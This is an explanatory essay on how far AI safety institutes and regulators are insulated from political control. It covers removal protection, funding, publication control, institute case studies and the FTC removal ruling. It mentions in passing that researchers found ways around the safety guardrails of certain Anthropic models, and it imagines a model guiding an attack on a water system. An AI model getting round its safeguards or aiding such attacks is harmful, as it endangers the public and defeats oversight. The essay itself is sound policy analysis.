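# How far AI safety institutes and regulators should be insulated from political removal

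## What political insulation means and why it is disputed

Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. Other public bodies regulate the companies that build the models. Political insulation means the legal or practical arrangements that make it harder for elected politicians to remove, defund, direct or silence either kind of body. Governments have insulated central banks, statistics offices and accident investigators in various ways for decades, and much of the argument about AI bodies comes from the debate over these older institutions.

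Suppose a testing body finds that a new model can guide an untrained person through an attack on a city's water system. The company that built the model has just promised a large data center in a region where the government needs votes, and the minister announced the deal in person. The head of the testing body wants to publish the finding next week, but the minister would rather keep it inside the department. Whether the public learns of it depends on who can dismiss the head, who signs off on reports, who writes next year's budget, and whether a law or only a press release created the body.

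### How politicians act on a public body, and what the law can do about it

Dismissal is the most direct form of political control over an official. Under at-will removal, a minister or president can dismiss an official at any time, for any reason or none. For-cause removal limits dismissal to reasons listed in a statute, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance, and a court can check whether the stated reason was real. Those reasons do not include publishing an unwelcome finding. This protection has become rare in the United States because, in its 2026 rulings, the Supreme Court held that officers who wield executive power (the power to carry out the laws) must generally be removable at will, though the Federal Reserve kept its protection.

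A government that cannot dismiss the head can wait for the term to end and appoint someone friendlier, though this is slower than dismissal. A multi-member board makes the wait longer because its members' terms end in different years. The law often also limits how many members may come from one party. On a five-member board with staggered five-year terms, one seat opens each year, so a new government needs about three years to choose a majority. But the government can leave seats empty until the board has too few members to vote.

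Political insulation also involves funding, because a legislature or ministry that sets a body's budget every year can shrink the body without dismissing anybody. Funding autonomy means income that does not depend on that yearly decision, such as fees, an endowment or a fixed share of another body's revenue. Fees could make the body financially dependent on the companies it tests if those companies pay them.

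A testing body's reporting line is the chain of people whose instructions its head must follow, and who usually see drafts first. If the body is part of a ministry, the line ends at the minister. A statute can take the minister out of the line by making the body a separate legal entity and barring ministers from giving instructions about particular cases, or by attaching the body to the legislature.

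Publication control is the power to decide whether, when and in what form findings are published. For a body that produces only findings, this power can matter more than tenure, since a minister who can hold back a report has little need to dismiss its author. The usual protections are a legal duty to publish and a release date fixed long in advance, which helps because a missing report then becomes news.

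A government can also change a body's purpose without touching its head, funding or reports. A statute that lists the body's duties prevents this, because only the legislature can amend the list. A body that a minister created by announcement lacks this protection. The British government did not have to amend any founding law when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit in February 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, describes the change of scope as a political decision rather than a technical one.

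Finally, staff rules govern how easily a ministry can transfer, replace or dismiss staff below the agency's head. Civil-service protections require the ministry to give a reason and let the employee appeal. The same rules tend to cap pay. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists restrictions on the treatment of civil servants among the reasons the institute finds it hard to hire.

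All of these are matters of formal independence, meaning what the law provides. Actual independence is how the body behaves and how politicians treat it, and the two often differ. An official with a secure term may still soften a report because budget talks are near or because they hope to be reappointed. A body with no legal protection may publish freely for years because each minister decides that interfering would look worse than the finding. A long period without interference is weak evidence that a body is safe, since ministers have no reason to punish one that has never published anything awkward.

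### Testing and regulating

An evaluation body tests AI models and reports what it finds, but it cannot approve a model, ban it or fine its maker. A regulator can make binding rules, investigate companies, and impose penalties or conditions.

South Korea separates its AI regulator from its AI Safety Institute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains that the country's AI law lets the science ministry inspect a company's premises, compel it to hand over data, order it to stop a practice, and fine it up to 30 million won (about 21,000 dollars). When the institute opened in November 2024, its director, Kim Myung-joo, promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

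A tester can justify more insulation than a regulator, because the democratic objection to insulation has much less force against it. A regulator uses the coercive power of the state, so the people subject to that power can reasonably ask that somebody they elected be answerable for it. A tester makes factual claims, which other experts with access to the model can check. The objection regains force if a legislature makes the release of a model depend on passing the test, or if government departments buy only models that have passed, because the tester's report then determines what a company may sell, whatever the statute calls the body.

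### The case for insulation

The main argument for political insulation is that governments cannot be trusted to keep some promises they would like to make. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and elections make it worse. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave it its classic form in 1977, with monetary policy as one of their examples.

Suppose a law requires every powerful new model to pass a safety test before release, but lets the minister waive the requirement. In spring, a company must decide whether to spend 20 million on the safety work its model needs to pass. If it skips the work, the model will fail in autumn, and the delay will cost the company 50 million unless the minister grants a waiver. Skipping the work has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of a waiver is above 60 percent. A company that puts the chance at 70 percent expects to lose 15 million by skipping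 the work, so it skips it.

In autumn, six weeks before the election, the minister must either let an unready model onto the market or face a headline about a delayed launch. A waiver is tempting, and the company knew in spring that it would be. If the decision instead belongs to an official whom the minister can neither dismiss nor instruct, the chance of a waiver drops close to zero. Skipping the work would then cost the company the full 50 million, so it does the work and launches on time. The minister gets a safer model and a launch before polling day, but only because the minister gave up the power to grant a waiver.

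This works only if the company believes that the regulator is independent in practice. The rule must also be worth keeping, because a commitment to a bad test makes that test harder to change. An evaluation body has no rule to waive, but it faces the same problem with publishing results. If a company expects a minister to suppress a bad result, it has less reason to fix the model before the test.

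A more familiar argument for insulation is that it helps keep expert staff. Judging whether a model can really help with a cyberattack takes specialists, and they will not stay long if their conclusions have to change whenever the cabinet does.

I think the argument for insulation that bears most directly on testers is that it lets outsiders trust what they publish, and this holds even if no minister ever interferes. If a minister could have stopped a report, outsiders cannot tell whether the testers found nothing or found something and kept quiet. A clean result from such a body is worth little, even to the company that earned it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) draws a related lesson from police use of AI. It argues that without an evaluator that has the standing to refuse, testing becomes a show that "safety-washes" decisions already taken, so the evaluator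 needs independence from vendors and also from the parts of government that have staked political capital on AI making public services more productive.

### The case against

Voters who dislike what a minister has done can remove the government, but they cannot remove an official whom the government has no power to dismiss. Defenders of insulation reply that legislators can still question the official, auditors can examine the body's accounts and courts can review its decisions. These are real checks, but none of them lets a majority of voters change what the body does.

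Insulation also makes errors last longer. For-cause protection allows removal for neglect of duty or malfeasance, so an official who works hard and follows the rules but is wrong about which dangers matter stays until the term ends. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes a field in which products change monthly or quarterly. At that pace, a tester appointed for five years might spend most of the term measuring the wrong thing.

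Closeness to ministers can also be useful. The Japanese report presents the institute's place inside government as an advantage because it can promote safety policy directly from there. An insulated body can publish a warning that nobody acts on.

In AI, the objection to insulation that deserves the most attention is that industry may gain the influence politicians give up. A public body is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because officials depend on companies for data, move in the same professional circles as the companies' engineers, and may want to work there next. Sometimes only a minister who can overrule the officials has both a reason and the power to stop this.

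A body can be insulated from politicians without being insulated from industry, and vice versa. Ministers might have no power over a testing body that depends on company fees, while a testing office inside a ministry can take no company money and still be silenced by a minister's phone call. Recent proposals for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that would evaluate AI systems, show how easily independence from industry is overlooked. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that much of the knowledge needed to design these bodies does not yet exist, while companies are already rushing to sign agreements with evaluators they choose themselves. Such an evaluator has some distance from ministers because it is private, but its client can still take the contract elsewhere.

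### What AI safety institutes do and why they are unusual

The institutes test models before or after release, research how to test them, help write technical standards and compare methods with their counterparts abroad. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) traces the British one to a government taskforce that became the institute in late 2023, with around £100 million and dozens of researchers. The American institute dates from November 2023, the same month as Britain's, and Japan's from February 2024. The American one, now called CAISI, has no legal protection of its own.

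AI safety institutes mostly have to ask for access to what they inspect, whereas older testing bodies can usually demand it. The British institute tests leading models before release, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, says it has more access than any other independent body, but that this access remains "dependent on goodwill rather than legal obligation". South Korea's institute works with OpenAI under a memorandum of understanding signed in June 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*. This reliance on cooperation limits what any removal protection can achieve. Even if no minister can dismiss an institute's head, the institute has nothing to test if companies stop sharing, and they share partly because a government backs the request.

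The institutes are also small. According to a March 2026 count by the Japanese institute, it had about 30 staff, CAISI and the EU's AI Office had about 60 each, and the British institute had about 200. A government can severely weaken a body that small by leaving a dozen posts unfilled, which leaves no dismissal for a court to review.

A full account of how a model helped testers design a weapon would be a set of instructions, so a government sometimes has a legitimate reason to withhold a finding. But outsiders cannot tell whether a finding is being withheld for that reason or because publishing it would be inconvenient, and the testers cannot rebut a claim of national security without disclosing what they found. A duty to publish everything works for unemployment figures but would be reckless here. The law would have to specify who decides what stays secret and who checks that decision.

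### Where four institutes sit in law

The AI safety institutes of Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore show that a government needs little legislation to set up a body that tests AI.

Japan's institute is the most closely tied to ministries. In a July overview, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) calls itself a "government-related organization" involving 12 ministries and agencies and five related organizations. Its secretariat sits in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the industry ministry and the Digital Agency. The status report says that the institute works on directives from the Cabinet Office and the ministries, and acknowledges that it is slow to respond because it is a "virtual organization" with many layers of governance. A December 2025 cabinet decision calls for roughly doubling its staff, but a later cabinet can reverse that decision.

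Canada put its institute inside the federal innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which leads it. The Logic reported that the money came from a 2024 budget allocation of 50 million Canadian dollars. Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes two research streams. In one, the research organization CIFAR funds projects that scientists propose, under a contribution agreement. In the other, the National Research Council carries out projects that the government directs. The CIFAR stream is somewhat removed from ministers, but a warning about a particular company's model would more likely come from the government-directed projects.

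Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital industry, designated an existing research center at Nanyang Technological University as the national AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to the university's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The Digital Trust Centre runs on a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars from IMDA and the National Research Foundation that began in October 2022. University staff may have more academic freedom than civil servants, but state agencies awarded both the title and the grant.

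South Korea is the exception because its institute has a statutory basis. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is headed "AI Safety Institute" in the contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), and a government release carried by Smart City Korea (2024) described the article as the basis for operating the institute. The institute had opened a month before the National Assembly passed the bill, as an affiliate of the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research center, nevertheless introduces the law as establishing the institute.

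| Country | Where the institute sits | What it rests on | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | Secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | An arrangement among 12 ministries and agencies | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| South Korea | Affiliate of ETRI | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Korea Legislation Research Institute; Asia Business Daily |
| Canada | Federal innovation department | A government decision and a budget allocation | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada; The Logic |
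| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Designation by IMDA and a research grant | Nanyang Technological University; Digital Trust Centre |

A statutory basis protects an institute less than it seems to. In South Korea, the statute makes it harder for a government to abolish the institute's function quietly, because that function is now in an act of the legislature. But according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), the law calls on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" the institute, so the minister can presumably designate a different one. The same ministry also has the power to investigate and fine AI companies and the job of promoting their industry.

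## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: a testing body with no legal protection

Unlike South Korea's institute, the American center is not provided for in any statute. The Commerce Department set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The commerce secretary chooses its director. Companies let it test their models under voluntary agreements, the first of which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024.

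In September 2024, during the center's first year, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would have established the center in law. The committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the endorsers. Companies that expect government testing anyway have reason to prefer a tester with a stable staff and known methods, and the center had no power to punish them. Congress never passed the bill, so when the presidency changed hands in January 2025, the center depended entirely on what the new administration wanted from it.

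### A new name and a new purpose

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. No statute listed the center's duties, so Lutnick could redefine its purpose by announcement, as British ministers had done with their institute four months earlier.

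The testing survived this better than one might have guessed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center was expected to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration, but it kept evaluating models. It published a report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and one on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. A few days later the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government test their models before and after release. The department had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the secretary's directives and the President's AI action plan.

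So a testing body can do useful work for a year or more with no legal protection. But the DeepSeek reports don't show whether it was free to publish findings that would embarrass the government, because reporting security flaws in a Chinese company's models did not embarrass officials in Washington.

### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, led the center for about four days in April 2026. There are two accounts of why Burns left. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in an open dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk.

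The Commerce Department gave a blander account, with an official telling Mitchell that it had decided to move in a different direction. In this version, Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Mitchell's story at first described Burns as leaving CAISI, and a note at the end records that the wording has changed. Both accounts can be true, since a department can stop onboarding someone because the White House objects.

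No law prevented this under either version of events. The director had no fixed term, and the secretary did not have to give a reason. For-cause protection might not have helped Burns, because it ordinarily begins only once an appointment takes effect. A statute would also have had to cover the selection of a director, for example by setting qualifications for the job or having an outside panel draw up the shortlist.

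There was a reasonable objection to Burns, who would have come straight from Anthropic and been judging a former employer's models, so the public could fairly question the results. Officials usually handle such a conflict by stepping aside from decisions about that company. But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and the reported objection concerned only Anthropic, which suggests that the quarrel with Anthropic mattered more than the conflict of interest. The episode probably also made it harder for the center to recruit other candidates. People who know the most advanced models from the inside mostly learned about them at a handful of companies, and any of them considering the job now has to guess which company will be out of favor by the time they start.

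Fall left after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported the resignation on 20 July and said that, according to a Commerce official, the appointment had always been temporary. Nothing in the public record shows that anyone forced Fall out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office three weeks earlier, became the center's acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent head in the coming weeks. It had not named one by 8 November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press investigation of the center.

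No law set a deadline for filling the post. Because of the vacancy, the center's head and the head's boss are now the same person, who also has to run a whole standards agency. If a White House official pressures the center, nobody has the full-time job of pushing back.

### The reports stop

The center had stopped publishing before Fall resigned. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. The center would keep testing models and sharing results inside government.

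The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, but later evidence supports its account. According to the wire report that ABC News carried in November, the center has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. A pause tied to the rollout of an order had by then lasted five months.

The center had no legal duty to publish and no fixed release dates, so officials could control publication by telling it to stop releasing reports, and they did not have to explain the decision to anyone. Stopping the reports did more harm than the changes of director, because the center kept testing and producing findings that the public could not see.

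Officials said they feared that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. That concern is serious, and it is a good reason to cut passages from some reports or hold a few back, but not to stop all of them, including reports on DeepSeek models that anyone can already download.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a version of this complaint in a letter on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help outside researchers and benchmark developers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He also supported the administration's security aims and praised the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service. He asked only that the center's research be published "to the extent possible".

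Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The commerce secretary, whose department contains the center, got a copy. The senator evidently knew that Cairncross and Kratsios were making the decisions. But such a letter is not binding, and the center was still not publishing in November.

### Classified testing under Executive Order 14409

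The pause was meant to accommodate Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

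The order also calls for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, on the design of the whole scheme. The NSA director makes the decision about the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser, CISA, and others from the Department of War, a list that does not include Commerce.

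The order moved only part of the center's testing elsewhere. The new process covers only cyber capabilities, the most urgent part of the work. Testing for chemical and biological risks stays with the center, and the order cancels none of its agreements with companies. Gizmodo, again drawing on the *Journal*, reports that some officials thought the order was assigning a new group to do what CAISI already did.

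No law prevented this, because no statute gave the center the task. The order contains a standard clause preserving any authority that the law grants to a department or its head. That clause would protect a testing body whose job Congress had defined, but not one whose job came from an earlier President's instructions.

There is a sensible case for the move. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than a standards agency does, its staff can handle secrets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI partly as an emerging means of attack. But the government gave up outside scrutiny. Scientists can rerun a published benchmark, find its mistakes and dispute its results, whereas they have to take a classified benchmark's results on trust. They may not hear about those results at all, because the agencies share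 assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The NSA is also an odd choice of neutral judge, because an agency that wants a model for its own work has an interest in how the government classifies that model. Mitchell, citing Axios, wrote in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had opened to only about 40 organizations.

### Export controls and decisions made around the center

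In the same month, the government showed that it could restrict a model without help from a testing body. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs a license. The models were back in use by early July.

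The President had just signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement for AI models. But the disclaimer covers only what Section 3 of that order authorizes, and Commerce already had separate power to control exports.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick's department led the technical discussions, with Cairncross, Kratsios's office, the NSA and the Treasury's chief information officer taking part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stood beside the President at the G7 summit while allies called for cooperation on safety standards. Axios blames personality clashes and poor communication for making the dispute worse. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had reported a clash between Cairncross and Bessent.

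CAISI's experts may well have taken part in the discussions, since they work for Commerce, but they could not have imposed or lifted the license requirement. Because the center's reports had stopped, the public had no CAISI evaluation to help it judge whether the guardrail problem justified the restriction or whether the fix justified ending it. Protecting the center's director from dismissal would have changed none of this, but a duty to publish, with a delay for dangerous details, might have given the public that evaluation.

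### Who the staff answer to

In the fall the administration renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The President had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). Little besides the name seems to have changed.

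The center's reporting line mattered more. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center about six months earlier. If that date is right, the White House began helping to run the center around the month Burns left, two months before Cairncross helped to halt its reports.

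The Associated Press investigation also reported in November that a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally, citing two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. An official who receives a written reassignment can show it to a lawyer or a congressional committee, but a standing informal request to keep an office informed leaves very little to contest. In any case, no statute fixed the center's place in the chain of command, so the secretary could share control of it with anyone he chose.

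The same report, which PBS News also ran as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), calls the center "an independent division of the Commerce Department". That is a mistake, and it makes the White House's involvement look like a breach of rules that never existed. CAISI is part of an agency within the department. The secretary can dismiss its head at will, and the secretary's directives shape its agreements with companies. When Fall spoke in May of "independent, rigorous measurement science", the phrase made sense if it meant that the testers do not work for the companies they test, but the center has never been independent of politicians.

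Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, had raised a similar worry in June. Its *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI risks. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but because no reports are coming out, nobody outside government could tell if it had.

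Others think the move could help the center, because being near the President could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. It was short of both. Its allocation was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A White House official told The Information that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made its AI decisions, citing coordination problems with Commerce. This argument is reasonable, since a small office three layers down in the Commerce Department is easy to overlook.

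The record so far gives the argument little support. During the months when Kratsios and Cairncross were reportedly co-managing the center, it lost its public voice and its permanent director, and an executive order gave its cyber testing to other agencies. The prospect of more funding is also a weak reason, because Congress sets the center's budget, although it usually considers a President's request for more.

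Closeness also makes the center depend on particular people. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had led AI policy in the White House, had both left or were leaving by the end of June. In October the President made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government, so the two officials CAISI's staff were to report to no longer had the final say, if they ever had it.

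### The bill to write the center into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) on 18 June 2026. The bill would establish the center in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. It would protect the center against only some of what happened to it.

The bill most strongly protects the center's purpose. The director "shall" evaluate advanced AI systems, including American ones, and the bill names cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A secretary who wanted the center to stop that work would need Congress to amend the law, whereas now a press release is enough. The bill also gives the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would secure much of the prominence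 that supporters of moving the center to the White House hope for, without making its staff report to White House officials.

The secretary appoints the director, who must be qualified for the job, but the bill has no provision on removal, sets no fixed term and lists no grounds for dismissal. It gives the secretary three months to appoint the first director but sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves. The bill would have allowed the department to drop Burns after four days and leave Fall's post empty, as it did.

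Under a clause of Obernolte's draft headed "Optional publication", the director "may" make an evaluation public if the director thinks it appropriate. The draft is dated 16 June, a week after the *Journal* reported the halt, so its drafters knew about the problem and still imposed no duty to publish. The clause helps a little, since it leaves the choice to the director rather than the secretary. But a secretary who can dismiss the director at any time has an obvious way to influence that choice.

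Under the bill, information that a developer gives the center could become public only with the developer's consent, and no government could use it to regulate the activity it concerns. Some confidentiality is necessary, because companies will not hand over unreleased models without it. But the bill does not clearly separate what a company supplies from what the testers discover. A developer could argue that a damaging test result reveals information about a model it shared in confidence, and so claim a veto over publishing the result. The bill might protect the center from politicians while making it more dependent on the industry.

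The bill authorizes a modest $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, but Congress must still vote the actual funds each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, a maximum with no guaranteed minimum. Even with $20 million, the center would have only about a quarter of its British counterpart's budget. At the committee's session on 25 June, Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want a higher figure to endanger the bill's later progress.

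Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted a cap of 15 on the technical experts the center may hire outside ordinary civil-service pay rules. Because AI companies pay far more than the government, that cap may constrain the center more than its budget does.

The law would also expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it at the end of 2026, it would lapse about three months into fiscal 2032, the last year for which it authorizes money. An expiry date gives legislators a chance to fix a badly designed body, which they may need in a field this young. It also means that opponents of the center could wait for the law to lapse instead of having to repeal it.

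The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 and describes the substitute text it adopted as making conforming and technical changes. Members added work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. None of the amendments on the committee's list deals with the director's tenure or a duty to publish.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a competing discussion draft in early June that would also write the center into law, with $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029, FedScoop reported. That draft would override many state AI laws as well, so the center's legal status would depend on a much larger dispute. H.R. 9363 has a simpler path to passage, but the bill tracker Modern Action still lists the June committee vote as its latest recorded action.

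## The Federal Trade Commission: for-cause removal and the multi-member board

Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) most of the legal protection that CAISI lacks, but the protection failed. The FTC is a regulator that enforces about 80 statutes, mainly on competition and consumer protection, and in 2026 it began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Its loss of independence therefore affects AI companies directly. It also shows how well the classic American design for independent agencies withstands political pressure.

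### Five commissioners and two parties

The 1914 law that created the FTC put five commissioners in charge. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them for staggered seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party, and the President may remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress had already used that phrase in 1887 for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, and later gave dozens of other agencies a similar structure.

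The parts of the design depend on one another. With five seats and seven-year terms, just under three seats come open in an average four-year presidency, so a President can usually appoint a majority but not the whole board. The party limit reserves two seats for people outside the President's party. The removal clause stops a President from dismissing commissioners to open seats sooner.

New Presidents usually gained a friendly majority sooner than the commissioners' terms suggest. The commissioners originally elected their own chair, but the President now chooses the chair from among them, and by custom the outgoing chair resigns, which frees a seat. The design's more lasting effect was to keep two members of the other party inside the agency. They could not win a vote, but they could read the files and publish a dissent if the chair dropped a strong case or brought a weak one for political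 reasons.

### From a postmaster to the FTC

The Constitution has no rule on removing officials apart from impeachment, so the courts had to work one out. President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court sided with Wilson. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that a President who must see that the laws are carried out has to be able to remove the people who carry them out.

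Nine years later the Court limited that principle. President Franklin Roosevelt had asked William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, to resign. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They held that the FTC worked partly like a legislature, by filling in the details of statutes, and partly like a court, by judging cases. They concluded that Congress could limit the reasons for removing its members because those members exercised no part of the executive power.

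Humphrey had died before the ruling, and his estate won only back pay. Roosevelt had wanted him off the commission and succeeded. The ruling protected later commissioners mainly because later Presidents did not try to remove them as Roosevelt had removed Humphrey.

The Court kept the result of *Humphrey's* long after it had stopped accepting its reasoning. *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) upheld removal protection for an independent counsel who investigated high officials. The justices asked whether the protection prevented the President from performing his constitutional duties, instead of sorting powers into types. They also conceded in a footnote that the FTC's 1935 powers would now be considered executive to some degree.

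In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court struck down for-cause protection for the head of an agency with a single director. It kept exceptions for expert multi-member boards and for some inferior officers, who work under a Senate-confirmed superior. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the bureau's problem by turning it into a multi-member agency, but in 2026 he wrote the opinion that ruled out that option.

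*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed dozens of officials with for-cause protection since January 2025, and that members of at least eight agencies sued. Lower courts followed *Humphrey's Executor* and ordered some of them back to work. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), an emergency order about the National Labor Relations Board, the Supreme Court let a dismissal stand while the lawsuit continued because the board probably exercised "considerable executive power".

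Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner dismissed in March 2025, also won in the trial court. On 2 September 2025 an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling because the 1935 precedent concerned the FTC itself, but the Supreme Court then suspended it and took the case. For-cause removal was still formally the law for the FTC, but Slaughter was kept out of office for most of the next year.

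### The majority in Trump v. Slaughter

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the FTC's removal clause by six votes to three. Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one President. The framers had watched state governors share power with councils, and they chose a single executive partly because voters can more easily tell whom to blame. One person cannot carry out every law, so the President needs officers. Roberts argued that these officers use the President's power, not their own, and that a President who cannot dismiss them does not control that power. He argued that the First Congress accepted this in 1789, when it set up the first departments on the assumption that the President could remove their heads.

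Roberts also disputed that protecting officials from removal makes them neutral experts. Roberts wrote that officials shielded from the President tend to become more dependent on Congress, so the agency is still political. An AI agency that needs a vote on its budget every year has a strong reason to please the committee that writes the budget, however secure its members' terms are.

Slaughter's lawyers had asked the justices to accept any reasonable limit that Congress placed on removal. Roberts replied that such a test has no natural stopping point, because Congress could use it to take control of the Commerce Department or the Environmental Protection Agency.

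The ruling then applied this principle to the FTC, which writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. Roberts called all of these functions executive, because an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*.

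An AI regulator that could write binding safety rules or fine a developer would clearly fall under this reasoning. Congress can still give it five members, long terms and a limit on how many members belong to one party, but it probably cannot stop the President from dismissing them at will.

### What the Court left open

The ruling leaves more room to insulate a body that only tests AI systems. Roberts wrote that an agency exercising no part of the executive power need not fall under the removal rule, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Citing *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), he contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join the part of the opinion containing this contrast, so that part had five votes.

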